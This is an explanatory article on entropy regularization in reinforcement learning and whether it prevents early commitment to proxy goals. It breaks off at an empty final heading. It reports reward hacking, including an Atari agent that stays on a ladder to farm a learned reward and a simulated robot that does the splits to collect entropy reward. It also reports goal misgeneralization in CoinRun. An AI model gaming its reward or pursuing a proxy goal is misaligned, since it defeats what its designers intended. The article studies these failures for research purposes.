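# Entropy regularization in reinforcement learning and early commitment to proxy goals

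## Background: random policies, proxies and early commitment

Entropy regularization is a reinforcement learning technique that favours policies whose choice of action stays partly random. It began as an engineering fix for learners that settle early on one way of acting and so stop finding out whether another would yield more reward. The added randomness keeps them trying alternatives. The technique is also of interest in AI safety, because if training can settle too early on an action, it may also settle too early on a goal that merely resembles the one the designer intended. It is much less clear whether the same randomness helps with that problem.

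### Learning by trial

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, usually a neural network, through trial and error. At each step the agent observes a *state* (such as the screen of a video game or the text of a conversation so far) and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state, and a *reward function* outputs a numerical reward. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, normally with a discount factor γ slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The *policy*, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return.

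Policy-gradient methods do this by adjusting the policy's probabilities directly. The simplest of them is REINFORCE, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out step by step. The current policy plays one episode. For every step of the episode the algorithm computes G, the discounted return from that step onward, and shifts the network's parameters θ accordingly (leaving aside one further discount factor):

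θ ← θ + η · G · ∇ log π(a|s)

Here η is a step size, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in parameter space that makes the action just taken more probable. An action that led to a large return therefore becomes more likely. Many versions first subtract a baseline (roughly the return the agent expects from that state) from G, so that an action gains probability only if it did better than expected.

The update has terms only for actions the policy took, so training can't reinforce an action until the agent tries it. If an action's probability in some state is 1%, the agent tries it about once in a hundred visits to that state; at 0.01%, it tries it about once in ten thousand. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that a fully deterministic policy never changes, because it collects no evidence that another action might be better.

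*Entropy* measures how far a policy is from that point. For one state it is

H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s),

where the sum runs over the available actions. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. Take a state with two actions. A 50/50 policy has an entropy of 0.69 nats, the most that two actions allow. At 90/10 the figure is 0.33, and at 99/1 it is 0.056. A policy that always picks the same action has an entropy of zero. With more actions the ceiling rises, to 1.39 nats for four and 4.61 for a hundred.

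An entropy term encourages the policy to keep its entropy high. It can be a bonus in the training loss at the states the agent visits. In *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*, entropy instead counts as reward at every step, so the agent also plans for future entropy. The weight on entropy relative to reward is the *temperature*, τ. In Murphy's example with τ = 1, an agent that estimates the rewards of two actions at 4.9 and 5.1 picks them 45% and 55% of the time. With estimates of 4 and 6, the split is 12% and 88%, and with estimates of 1 and 9, the agent almost never picks the worse-looking action. A fixed temperature therefore preserves randomness mostly where the agent's reward estimates are close, and much less where it already has a strong (possibly mistaken) preference.

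### Two kinds of proxy

"Proxy" covers two different failures, and an entropy term bears on them differently.

In the first case, the reward function measures something close to what the designer wants but not the same, and the agent scores well while doing badly by the designer's standard. This is *reward hacking*, and the faulty measure is a *proxy reward*. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an example from Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who trained agents on Atari games with learned reward functions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to cross a ladder to fetch a key and finish the level. The learned reward function rewarded reaching the top of the ladder, since good outcomes usually follow from there. Finishing the level would end the game and the reward, so the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely, where it could keep collecting reward.

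In the second case, called *goal misgeneralization*, the reward is right but the agent still learns the wrong goal. In the standard example, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else, which is what the designers wanted. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin lay at the far right, against a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

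Raw scores can make this failure look like partial success. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the training, the agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A scripted player that ignored the coin and only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%. The agent probably collected most of its coins because they happened to lie in its way.

"Goal" here means the reward function that the agent's behaviour appears to optimize, which need not correspond to any single part of the network. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with a policy and a *critic*, which estimates future return. When they then made the end wall permeable, the critic assigned its highest value to standing at the wall, but the policy ran through the wall and kept going right in all 114 cases where the agent reached it. The policy and critic had learned two different proxies in the same training run instead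 of the coin.

In a footnote, Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two failures by how well the failing agent scores on its training reward function. The agent on the ladder scores highly, while the CoinRun agent scores poorly because running past the coin earns nothing. A better reward function would have got the first agent off the ladder, but the CoinRun reward function was already correct, and changing the training levels helped instead. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of them greatly reduced the failure. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to learn to find them anywhere.

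Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) defined this formally in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. A *proxy goal* is a reward function that calls for much the same behaviour as the true goal in most training situations but radically different behaviour in some new ones. They call a level "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Training on such a level never penalizes optimal pursuit of the proxy. If a share α of the training levels does distinguish the two goals, and returns lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy optimally everywhere loses at most α on average. Training that stops within ε of the best possible return can therefore end with this policy if α is no larger than ε. This shows only that the failure is possible. Which goal an agent learns depends on what the network and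 the training method find easier to learn, and running right is plausibly easier than recognizing a coin.

The CoinRun agent's training included an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01. Langosco and colleagues did not vary this weight, so their experiment gives no estimate of the bonus's effect. It does show that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when trained with an entropy bonus.

### Path dependence and the hypothesis

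The worry about early commitment assumes that what an agent learns first shapes what it learns next. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process. If path dependence is high, a feature that the network learns early can remove the pressure to learn another that would do the same job. For example, an agent that already reaches every coin by running right has little to gain from learning what a coin looks like. If path dependence is low, later training overwrites early solutions, and the order of learning hardly matters. The post does not take a side, and its commenters disagreed. One was willing to bet on "basically no path dependence" for most current architectures, while another pointed out that different random seeds give quite different results in almost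 any reinforcement-learning paper. The second commenter also suggested that path dependence is a property of a particular training process and that one can try to change it, which seems right.

There is evidence that training order matters. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), networks trained on simple material before complex material were 2.4 percentage points more accurate than networks trained with no such ordering. The reverse order lowered accuracy on exceptions to the rule by 12.9 points, though some of that drop could be a recency effect, since the last block of training in that condition contained no exceptions. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports that goals learnt early can persist through later training.

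In reinforcement learning, unlike other kinds of training, the policy generates its own data, so a policy that has come to favour running right mostly sees the consequences of running right. Making its actions more random directly changes the data it collects. But early commitment can also arise through the network itself, where action randomness has much less effect. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run using Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used maximum-entropy algorithm. In one condition, they collected 100 data points, updated the agent 100,000 times on those alone, and then resumed normal training. Almost a million further steps of experience did not repair the damage.

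In a follow-up experiment, they took an agent that was failing after milder overtraining (nine updates per step) and gave its stored experience to a freshly initialized copy. The copy learned quickly and approached the best performance on the task, so the failing agent had been collecting usable data but could not learn from it. Periodically resetting the networks while keeping the stored data raised Soft Actor-Critic's typical score across a set of control tasks from 501 to 656. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), later work has moved away from early overfitting as the explanation and towards measurable faults such as dead neurons and growing parameters. Both experiments measure performance, not goals, and the 100,000 updates are an extreme that nobody would use in practice. Still, they suggest that a policy with plenty of entropy is not necessarily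 easy to retrain.

The hypothesis is that a policy kept random commits later and needs fewer steps of further training to correct. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reported the first effect, finding that adding the policy's entropy to the training objective improved exploration "by discouraging premature convergence to suboptimal deterministic policies". The second follows from how often a policy tries each action. If the designer discovers a mistake and changes the reward so that a neglected action is now the right one, a policy with a 99/1 split between the two actions tries it about once in a hundred attempts, while a policy with an 80/20 split tries it about once in five. The 2016 claim concerns suboptimal actions under a reward that everyone accepts, and neither claim, as engineers originally meant it, was about goals.

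### Random actions and uncertain goals

Extending the hypothesis to goals makes it easy to confuse randomness over actions with uncertainty about which goal is right. Either can occur without the other, so a policy with high entropy may not reflect any uncertainty about the goal.

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) gives a small problem that shows the difference between them. An agent repeatedly picks one of N actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either +2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent does not know which. Every other action gives slightly less than 1. The two possible worlds differ only in their reward function, so the problem is a simple case of not knowing what the right goal is. The agent should try action 2 once. If the reward is +2, it keeps choosing action 2. If the reward is −2,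 it switches permanently to action 1 and ends up with 3 less in total than an agent that knew from the start. When there are more than three rounds, no algorithm has a better worst case.

An agent that randomizes by temperature and considers both worlds equally likely estimates the value of action 2 as the average of +2 and −2, which is 0, so action 2 looks like the worst option. With a hundred actions, a value of 0.99 for each of actions 3 to 100, and τ = 1, the agent picks action 2 about 0.4% of the time, or once in 270 tries. Its policy is nearly as random as possible, with an entropy of 4.60 nats out of a maximum of 4.61, yet it almost never tries the one action that would reveal which world it is in. Raising the temperature barely helps, because even a uniformly random policy picks action 2 only once in a hundred tries. The best algorithm, by contrast, chooses its first action deterministically.

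O'Donoghue and colleagues criticize an approach that derives entropy-regularized methods from probability theory and describes the resulting policy as a kind of posterior belief. They object that this "belief" is generally not closely related to what the agent should conclude from its data. They grant that the methods perform well on problems where exploration is not the bottleneck, which include many practical ones.

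The same gap appears in CoinRun. An agent that runs right nine times out of ten and otherwise jumps about is seeking the right-hand wall, only noisily. Its behaviour does not represent the possibility that the coin was the goal. An agent that was unsure whether the goal was the coin or the wall could act quite deterministically. It might go to the coin first, since it would lose little by doing so if the goal turned out to be the wall.

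Action randomness can still help against proxies, even without any representation of doubt, provided that the extra actions produce evidence. They could not do so in the original CoinRun training levels, because the coin was at the wall and a stray jump earned the same reward whether the goal was the coin or the wall. If the coin is somewhere else, an agent that runs straight to the wall gets no reward, while one that still wanders has some chance of hitting the coin and receiving a reward of 10.

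## Choosing the form of the entropy term

The form of the entropy term, as well as its weight, affects which extra actions an agent tries and where it tries them. The two common forms look similar in code, but one can give an agent an incentive to avoid finishing its task.

### The entropy bonus

The entropy bonus is the older of the two forms. Williams and Peng (1991), in *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used variants of REINFORCE to search for the optima of several test functions. These problems had no states. The network output a guess, received a reward based on the function's value there, and adjusted. One variant also encouraged higher entropy in the guesses and did especially well on the more hierarchically organized tasks.

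*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* carried the idea over to A3C, an algorithm for training deep networks on Atari games and simulated robots. At each state the agent visits, A3C moves the policy's parameters in the direction

∇ log π(a|s) · (R − V(s)) + τ ∇H(π(·|s))

where R is the return that followed and V(s) is the critic's estimate of that return. The first part is REINFORCE with a baseline. The second part pushes the action probabilities at that state towards equality.

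Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, included the same bonus as an optional part of PPO, a widely used method that limits how much a single update can gain by changing the policy. They left the bonus out of their own comparisons on simulated robots. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) still says it "can encourage exploration". An agent trained with PPO may therefore have been trained with or without an entropy term.

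In both algorithms, R and V(s) contain only task reward, so the agent isn't rewarded for reaching states where it will act more randomly. The bonus keeps the agent trying alternatives at the states it still reaches, but has no direct effect elsewhere. If the agent stops taking a left-hand path, the bonus no longer maintains the randomness of its choices further along that path, and updates at other states can make those choices less random because the network shares parameters across states.

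### Entropy as part of the reward

As a formula, the maximum-entropy objective is

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( rₜ + τ H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

This form came from work on a different problem, predicting what people will do. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) inferred drivers' preferences from their routes. Many stochastic policies can reproduce the average features of someone's observed behaviour, so the method chose the distribution with the highest entropy. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) extended the method to settings where the agent learns how the world responds only after acting. *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010) applied the approach to data that included more than 100,000 miles of taxi driving.

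The optimal policy has a simple form. Take a single state and suppose the agent knows the value Q(a) of each action. It should choose probabilities π(a) that maximize

Σ π(a) Q(a) + τ H(π).

Define

V = τ log Σ exp(Q(a)/τ)

π\*(a) = exp((Q(a) − V)/τ)

V is exactly the number that makes the π\*(a) sum to 1. Rearranging the second line gives Q(a) = V + τ log π\*(a). Substituting this into the objective gives

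Σ π(a) Q(a) + τ H(π) = V − τ KL(π ‖ π\*)

where KL(π ‖ π\*) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π\*(a)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. So π\* is the best policy, and V is its score. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, give a slightly more general version of this argument.

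π\* is the *Boltzmann policy*: each action's probability is proportional to exp(Q/τ). V is the *soft value* of the state. It lies between the value of the best action and that value plus τ log N, where N is the number of actions. For a task with many steps, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted soft value of the next state:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

Ziebart and colleagues solve this by working backwards from the last step. If V were the plain maximum of Q, the procedure would be ordinary value iteration, which finds a policy that maximizes reward.

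An entropy bonus leads to the same exponential formula, at least when training converges exactly and each state has its own adjustable probabilities, but Q is then the ordinary return, without any future entropy.

Suppose a state offers three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the episode ends after the choice. The two forms then coincide, and the Boltzmann policy looks like this:

| τ | P(1.0) | P(0.9) | P(0.1) | Expected reward | Entropy (nats) | Soft value |
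|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.0001 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 1.84 |

The odds between two actions depend only on the gap between their values, divided by τ. A gap of 0.1 at τ = 0.1 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a gap of 0.9 gives about 8,100 to 1. (Multiplying all rewards by ten therefore has the same effect as dividing τ by ten, so a temperature means little without the reward scale.)

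If these values come from a proxy reward, the designer may want an action other than the one worth 1.0. If that is the action worth 0.9, the agent uses it regularly at either temperature. If it is the action worth 0.1, the agent tries it about once in 11,000 visits at τ = 0.1. At τ = 1 the agent tries it about once in six visits, but gives up a fifth of the proxy reward. An entropy term can therefore keep the right action in use with little loss of proxy reward only when the proxy ranks that action a close second.

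Entropy regularization helps most when actions are exactly tied. Without an entropy term, any split between two equally good actions is optimal, including 100/0, and training can drift to either extreme. Cen and Chi (2023), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*, note that entropy regularization makes the optimal policy unique. For two tied actions, the formula for that policy gives a 50/50 split at any temperature above zero. So if two candidate goals require different actions that earn the same reward, the policy keeps both behaviours. This would not have helped in CoinRun, where reaching the coin and reaching the wall required the same actions.

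### From soft Q-learning to soft actor-critic

With three actions, the agent can compute the Boltzmann policy directly, but a robot with continuous joint controls can't, because it can't sum over all its possible actions. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) addresses this with soft Q-learning, which trains one network to estimate Q and a second to sample actions from approximately the Boltzmann distribution.

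*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) replaced the sampler with a policy that is easier to handle, such as a Gaussian (a bell curve over actions). Training alternates between moving the critic towards the reward plus the discounted soft value of the next state and moving the policy towards the Boltzmann distribution for the current Q. Both updates are performed at states stored from past experience. Unlike an entropy bonus in A3C or PPO, the algorithm can therefore keep the policy random in states the agent has stopped visiting, for as long as those states stay in the store.

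A Gaussian policy can also collapse onto one option. Suppose a robot can steer left or right around an obstacle, both equally good, but hits it by going straight. The Boltzmann policy splits evenly between left and right. A Gaussian has only one peak, and when the two good options are far apart, the best fit centers on one of them. If that is left, the policy keeps some entropy by varying how it steers left, but it no longer tries steering right. Soft Q-learning's sampling network can represent both peaks.

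### What changes when the agent plans for entropy

*Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues, 2019) gives the gradient of the maximum-entropy objective. It contains the same τ∇H term as the entropy bonus, but Q also includes all future entropy.

Suppose an agent first goes left or right. The left-hand state offers ten actions and the right-hand state only one, and every path ends with a reward of 1. With an entropy bonus, the first choice is 50/50 because both sides return 1, so the single path on the right has a probability of 50% and each of the ten on the left has 5%. Under the maximum-entropy objective without discounting, going left is worth an extra τ log 10, where τ is the temperature. The agent then goes left ten times out of eleven, and all eleven paths are equally likely. This holds at any temperature, because τ cancels when the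 rewards are equal.

The maximum-entropy objective gives an agent a reason to stay where it has choices, which a designer who worries about early commitment may well want. But entropy depends on how many actions the agent has, not on whether they lead to different outcomes. If the ten actions were buttons that all did the same thing, the agent would still go left ten times out of eleven.

Including entropy in the return can also discourage the agent from finishing the task. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, built a chain of five positions in which each step gives a reward of −0.05 and the episode ends only when the agent reaches the right-hand end. With τ fixed at 0.2, a new, nearly random policy receives an entropy reward of about 0.14 per step. Staying in the chain therefore gives a net reward of about 0.09 per step, while reaching the end gives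 no extra reward. Soft Actor-Critic made hardly any progress on this task, but a variant with the same settings that kept entropy in the policy update and removed it from the return learned the task well.

The same thing happened with a simulated two-legged robot whose task was to walk forward. About a million steps into training, the robot started doing the splits, which kept the episode running to its time limit while it collected entropy reward. The algorithm was lowering τ automatically, and by about 1.2 million steps the entropy reward had decayed. But the robot was still doing the splits at 2 million steps, and the policy took a long time to recover.

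The entropy term itself caused this early commitment to a proxy, and the habit outlasted the reward that produced it. The result comes from only one environment, but it matters for anyone who adds entropy to the reward to protect against proxies. With continuous actions, entropy can also be negative (a uniform choice over an interval of width 0.5 has an entropy of −0.69). The entropy term then reduces the agent's reward at each step, which gives it a reason to end the episode early.

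Yu and colleagues recommend removing entropy from the return, or at least subtracting its running average so that it neither rewards nor penalizes long episodes. Across a larger set of control tasks, leaving entropy out of the return matched or beat including it in both performance and robustness. Schulman and colleagues had earlier compared the two on six Atari games and found that including it was "the same or possibly better". For most purposes, the entropy bonus, which leaves entropy out of the return, looks like the safer default. The maximum-entropy objective, which includes it, makes sense when the designer specifically wants the agent to seek out states with more choices and has checked how that affects episode length.

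### Entropy terms and KL penalties

An entropy term is a special case of a *KL penalty*, which charges the policy for moving away from a chosen reference policy. Let the reference be the uniform policy u, which gives each of N actions a probability of 1/N. Then

KL(π ‖ u) = Σ π(a) log(N π(a)) = log N − H(π)

and therefore

−τ KL(π ‖ u) = τ H(π) − τ log N.

The last term is a constant, so the two objectives have the same best policy for a single decision and for tasks that have a fixed length or never end. If the agent can end the episode, the constant matters because its total grows with the number of steps. With discrete actions, an entropy reward is never negative, so it favours long episodes, while a KL penalty never adds reward, so it favours short ones. In the five-position chain, replacing the entropy reward with a KL penalty towards uniform would change the reward for a random step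 from 0.09 to −0.05, and the agent would no longer have a reason to stay.

The reference can also be a trained policy. The derivation above goes through almost unchanged, and the optimal policy becomes

π(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/τ).

If the reference policy picks the three earlier actions, worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, with probabilities of 1%, 98% and 1%, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with τ = 1 picks them about 1.1%, 98.4% and 0.5% of the time. Raising τ further moves the policy towards the reference rather than an even split, so a strong KL penalty can leave the policy nearly deterministic. Lowering τ to 0.1 raises the probability of the best action only to 2.7%, compared with 73% under an entropy term of the same strength. If the reference never takes an action, the penalized policy never takes it either, whatever its reward.

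Whether it helps to penalize divergence from a reference policy depends on the reference. A uniform reference gives every available action some probability, including harmful and pointless ones. A trained reference can already exclude those, which is a large advantage for language models because most possible next words are nonsense in any given context. But unlike an entropy term, a penalty toward a trained reference favours past behaviour. If the reference already pursues the proxy goal, the penalty keeps the new policy close to it and slows later correction.

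A penalty on the distance from the *previous* policy limits how fast the policy changes, but not how much it changes in total. Schulman and colleagues tested such a penalty in the PPO paper, with a fixed target for the KL divergence per update. One of the targets they tried was 0.01 nats. At that rate, a policy can go from 50/50 to 99/1 between two actions in about ten updates, because the reference policy moves along with it.

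### Actions, sequences and states

All the terms so far measure the entropy of the agent's choice at a single state. Adding these up over an episode gives the entropy of the whole sequence of choices, which Ziebart and colleagues call causal entropy:

H(sequence) = Σₜ E[ H(π(·|sₜ)) ]

It leaves out randomness that comes from the environment. Without discounting, the maximum-entropy objective rewards exactly this sum, which is why all eleven paths in the left-or-right example were equally likely.

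Total entropy can stay high even when the one choice that matters becomes nearly deterministic. Suppose an episode contains a hundred trivial 50/50 choices, such as which foot to move first, and one choice between heading for the coin and heading for the wall. If that choice is also 50/50, the total is 70.0 nats. If it shifts to 99/1, the total falls to 69.4, a drop of less than 1%. Someone watching average entropy during training would probably miss it. Algorithms that adjust τ to hold average entropy at a target probably wouldn't correct it either, since the trivial choices can meet the target by themselves.

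Action entropy is also a poor measure of how widely the agent explores. An agent that steps left or right at random along a corridor has the highest possible action entropy, but after 100 steps it is typically only about ten steps from its start. An agent that always steps right has an action entropy of zero and sees 100 new positions. If the coin is 50 steps to the right, the second agent reaches it within those 100 steps, and the first very likely doesn't.

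Two papers from 2019 therefore proposed regularizing the distribution of states that the agent visits. *Marginalized State Distribution Entropy Regularization in Policy Optimization* uses the overall distribution of visited states, and *Entropy Regularization with Discounted Future State Distribution in Policy Gradient Methods* uses a version that gives less weight to states visited later. If d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s, the entropy to keep high is −Σ d(s) log d(s).

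For the problem of proxies, an entropy bonus on the states the agent visits is closer to what a designer needs than one on its actions, because an agent that spreads out over the level is more likely to run into a coin that isn't at the wall. The state bonus is harder to implement. The policy network outputs action probabilities directly, but the designer has to estimate how often the agent visits each state. The state bonus also doesn't prevent the agent from always choosing the same action in a given state. An agent that always steps right covers the corridor evenly, but it never learns what other actions would have led to at any position.

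## How entropy slows commitment and speeds correction

Policy-gradient training learns slowly about actions the policy rarely takes, so a policy trained for a long time on the wrong reward can need a long time to unlearn it. Entropy regularization can shorten that time enormously or hardly at all, depending on the temperature, the optimizer and when the designer applies it.

### Why neglected actions stay neglected

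With a small set of actions, the policy usually has a *softmax* form. Each action has an adjustable score θ(s,a) in each state, and its probability is proportional to exp(θ(s,a)). Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the gradient of the expected return J with respect to one score:

∂J/∂θ(s,a) = d(s) · π(a|s) · A(s,a) / (1 − γ)

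Here d(s) is the (discounted) share of time that the agent spends in state s, and A(s,a) is the action's *advantage*, or how much better it is than the policy's average in that state. The action's probability multiplies its update. If two actions have the same advantage but probabilities of 1% and 50%, the score of the second rises fifty times as fast. This factor reflects how often the agent would try each action, but it remains even in the exact gradient, computed without sampling.

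Mei and colleagues show the consequences in a *bandit*, a problem with a single state. Its three actions are worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, the same values as in the earlier table. If the policy initially gives these actions probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, training without entropy gets close to the best policy within 100 updates. If the initial probabilities are 1%, 5% and 94%, training moves towards the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 updates to escape.

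The difference follows from the formula. From the second starting point, the average reward is 0.149. The best action's score rises in proportion to 0.01 × 0.851, or 0.0085, while the second-best action's rises faster, in proportion to 0.05 × 0.751, or 0.038. Once the second-best action dominates, the average reward is close to 0.9. The best action then has an advantage of only about 0.1, which is multiplied by a tiny probability, so its score rises very slowly.

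### Two actions in full

With only two actions, we can calculate how long a correction takes. The calculation below is an illustration based on the formula above, not a published result.

Suppose the proxy reward favours action 1, the designer intends action 2, and action 1 has a reward advantage of Δ. Let g = θ₁ − θ₂, which equals the log-odds log(π₁/π₂). At g = 0 the two actions are equally likely, and at g = 4.6 action 1 has a probability of 99%.

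The average reward is π₁r₁ + π₂r₂, so action 1 has an advantage of π₂Δ and action 2 an advantage of −π₁Δ. Multiplying each by the action's own probability gives

dθ₁/dt = π₁π₂Δ and dθ₂/dt = −π₁π₂Δ,

and therefore dg/dt = 2π₁π₂Δ. An entropy term adds −τ log π(a) to the reward of each action, which changes the difference between them from Δ to Δ − τg:

dg/dt = 2π₁π₂(Δ − τg)

Time t is the number of updates multiplied by the step size, so at a step size of 0.1 one unit is ten updates.

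The bracket is the net push towards the proxy action. It reaches zero at g = Δ/τ, where the policy is the Boltzmann policy from the previous section. The factor 2π₁π₂ scales the speed. It falls from 0.5 at even odds to 0.02 at odds of 99 to 1 and 0.00009 at g = 10, which slows movement both towards and away from the proxy action.

Without entropy, the equation has the exact solution g + sinh g = Δt for a policy that starts at even odds. If the designer corrects the reward, so that Δ changes from 1 to −1, g retraces its path at the same speed. Returning to even odds therefore takes exactly as long as the training on the wrong reward did, so 1,000 units of that training take another 1,000 units to reverse.

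With entropy, the push after the correction is −(1 + τg), which is stronger than the push of 1 − τg that built up the habit. Numerical integration gives these times:

| τ | Time to reach 99/1 | Time from 99/1 back to even odds | Intended action's probability once training settles | Time from there back to even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 54 | falls towards 0 | as long as the training lasted |
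| 0.1 | 85 | 40 | 0.00005 | about 5,800 |
| 0.5 | never | – | 0.12 | about 3.7 |

At τ = 0.1, entropy delays commitment somewhat and speeds up an early correction somewhat. But if training continues until the policy settles, the intended action is almost gone and the correction takes about 5,800 units. At τ = 0.5, the policy never gets far from even odds, and the correction takes about 3.7 units. (The price is that the policy also takes the lower-reward action 12% of the time when the training reward was right all along.)

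Most of this difference comes from where the correction starts. When the correction begins, the push on a policy that has settled at g = 1/τ is −2, half from the new reward and half from the entropy term. Entropy at most doubles the speed of the correction at any point. It helps more beforehand, by keeping g from growing so large that 2π₁π₂ is tiny.

### How much depends on the optimizer

The *natural policy gradient* is an alternative to the ordinary gradient. It measures the size of an update by how much the policy's probabilities change, not by how much its parameters change. For a softmax policy with a separate score for each action, this cancels the action's own probability from the update, and the two-action equation becomes

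dg/dt = Δ − τg.

The policy settles at the same point as before, g = Δ/τ, but after the same correction it returns to even odds in (log 2)/τ, or about 6.9 units at τ = 0.1 and 1.4 at τ = 0.5. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the correction five times faster, compared with about 1,600 times faster under the ordinary gradient. Without entropy, a policy that has reached g = 10 takes only 10 units to return, compared with about 11,000 under the ordinary gradient. Much of the benefit of entropy in the first calculation therefore comes from compensating for a weakness of the ordinary gradient, which a designer can also address by changing the optimizer.

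Other updates have a similar effect. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026) analyses a bandit update whose escape time grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the wrong action's probability and the right one's. With two actions, that logarithm is g, so the escape time grows with g, whereas under the ordinary gradient it grows roughly as exp(g).

These calculations assume that the optimizer knows the reward of both actions. An agent that learns from experience has to try the neglected action first. Whichever optimizer it uses, it does so about once in 22,000 attempts at the settled point for τ = 0.1, and about once in eight at τ = 0.5. Lu, Aghaei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs*, point out that natural-gradient methods lose their guarantee of reaching the best policy when the agent estimates gradients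 from samples, because their aggressive updates can quickly commit to a suboptimal action. So the optimizer that corrects fastest in these calculations may commit too early when the agent learns from samples, and an entropy term is still useful because it keeps the agent gathering evidence about the neglected action.

With continuous actions, the way the policy approximates its target also matters. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (Chan, Silva and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of fitting a policy π to the Boltzmann distribution π\*, minimizing either KL(π ‖ π\*), as Soft Actor-Critic does, or KL(π\* ‖ π). In small problems with continuous actions, the first sometimes converged faster but to a suboptimal solution. The second kept a wider spread of actions and explored more in a maze, although its final policy could be worse, particularly with strong entropy regularization.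 The two methods did not differ significantly with discrete actions or on standard benchmarks, so the choice probably matters mainly when several separate actions look good.

### What the convergence proofs establish

Mei and colleagues proved that, without entropy, exact softmax policy gradients reduce the shortfall in return relative to the best policy in proportion to 1/t. They also proved that no better rate is possible with step sizes up to 1, because in a bandit the shortfall is eventually at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ here is the gap between the best and second-best rewards. The two-action solution shows the same behaviour, since for large t and Δ = 1, g is close to log(2t) and the losing action's probability falls as about 1/(2t).

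With a fixed τ above zero, the shortfall in the entropy-regularized objective shrinks exponentially, as e^(−Ct) for some constant C. The reason is that the regularized optimum keeps every action's probability above zero, so the updates do not fade away as training approaches it. In a bandit, each update shrinks the remaining error in the scores by at least a factor of

1 − τη · minₐ π(a),

where η is the step size. But when the smallest probability is tiny, this factor is very close to 1. In the two-action example at τ = 0.5, the remaining distance to the settled point eventually falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 10 units or so. At τ = 0.1, the same reduction takes about 110,000 units. Both rates are exponential, but the second would be useless in most training runs.

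The proofs also assume favourable conditions: the policy has a separate score for every action in every state, the gradients are exact, and training starts in every state with some probability. Mei and colleagues give a counterexample without the last condition, in which training never starts in one state and can settle on a policy that is not optimal there. An entropy term on the policy's actions would not fix this, because the agent never reaches that state.

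Later work relaxes some of the other conditions. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) proves the 1/t rate without entropy for any constant step size, and *Small steps no more* (2025) shows that sampled gradients in bandits converge to the best action for arbitrary learning rates. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) extends the fast rate to policies without a separate score for every state and action. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an exponential rate for the natural gradient with entropy. It also notes that entropy adds curvature to the objective but does not generally make it concave (a single hill without flat stretches or side peaks) unless τ is unreasonably large.

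Under the conditions of these proofs, a policy without entropy also eventually reaches the action that is best according to the training reward, so lock-in is temporary. If that reward is a proxy, the theorem with entropy describes fast convergence to a policy that mostly pursues the proxy. Fast convergence is compatible with slower commitment because the policy converges to a less extreme target. But a faster convergence rate is not evidence that the policy is any closer to the designer's goal.

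### Flat regions and connected optima

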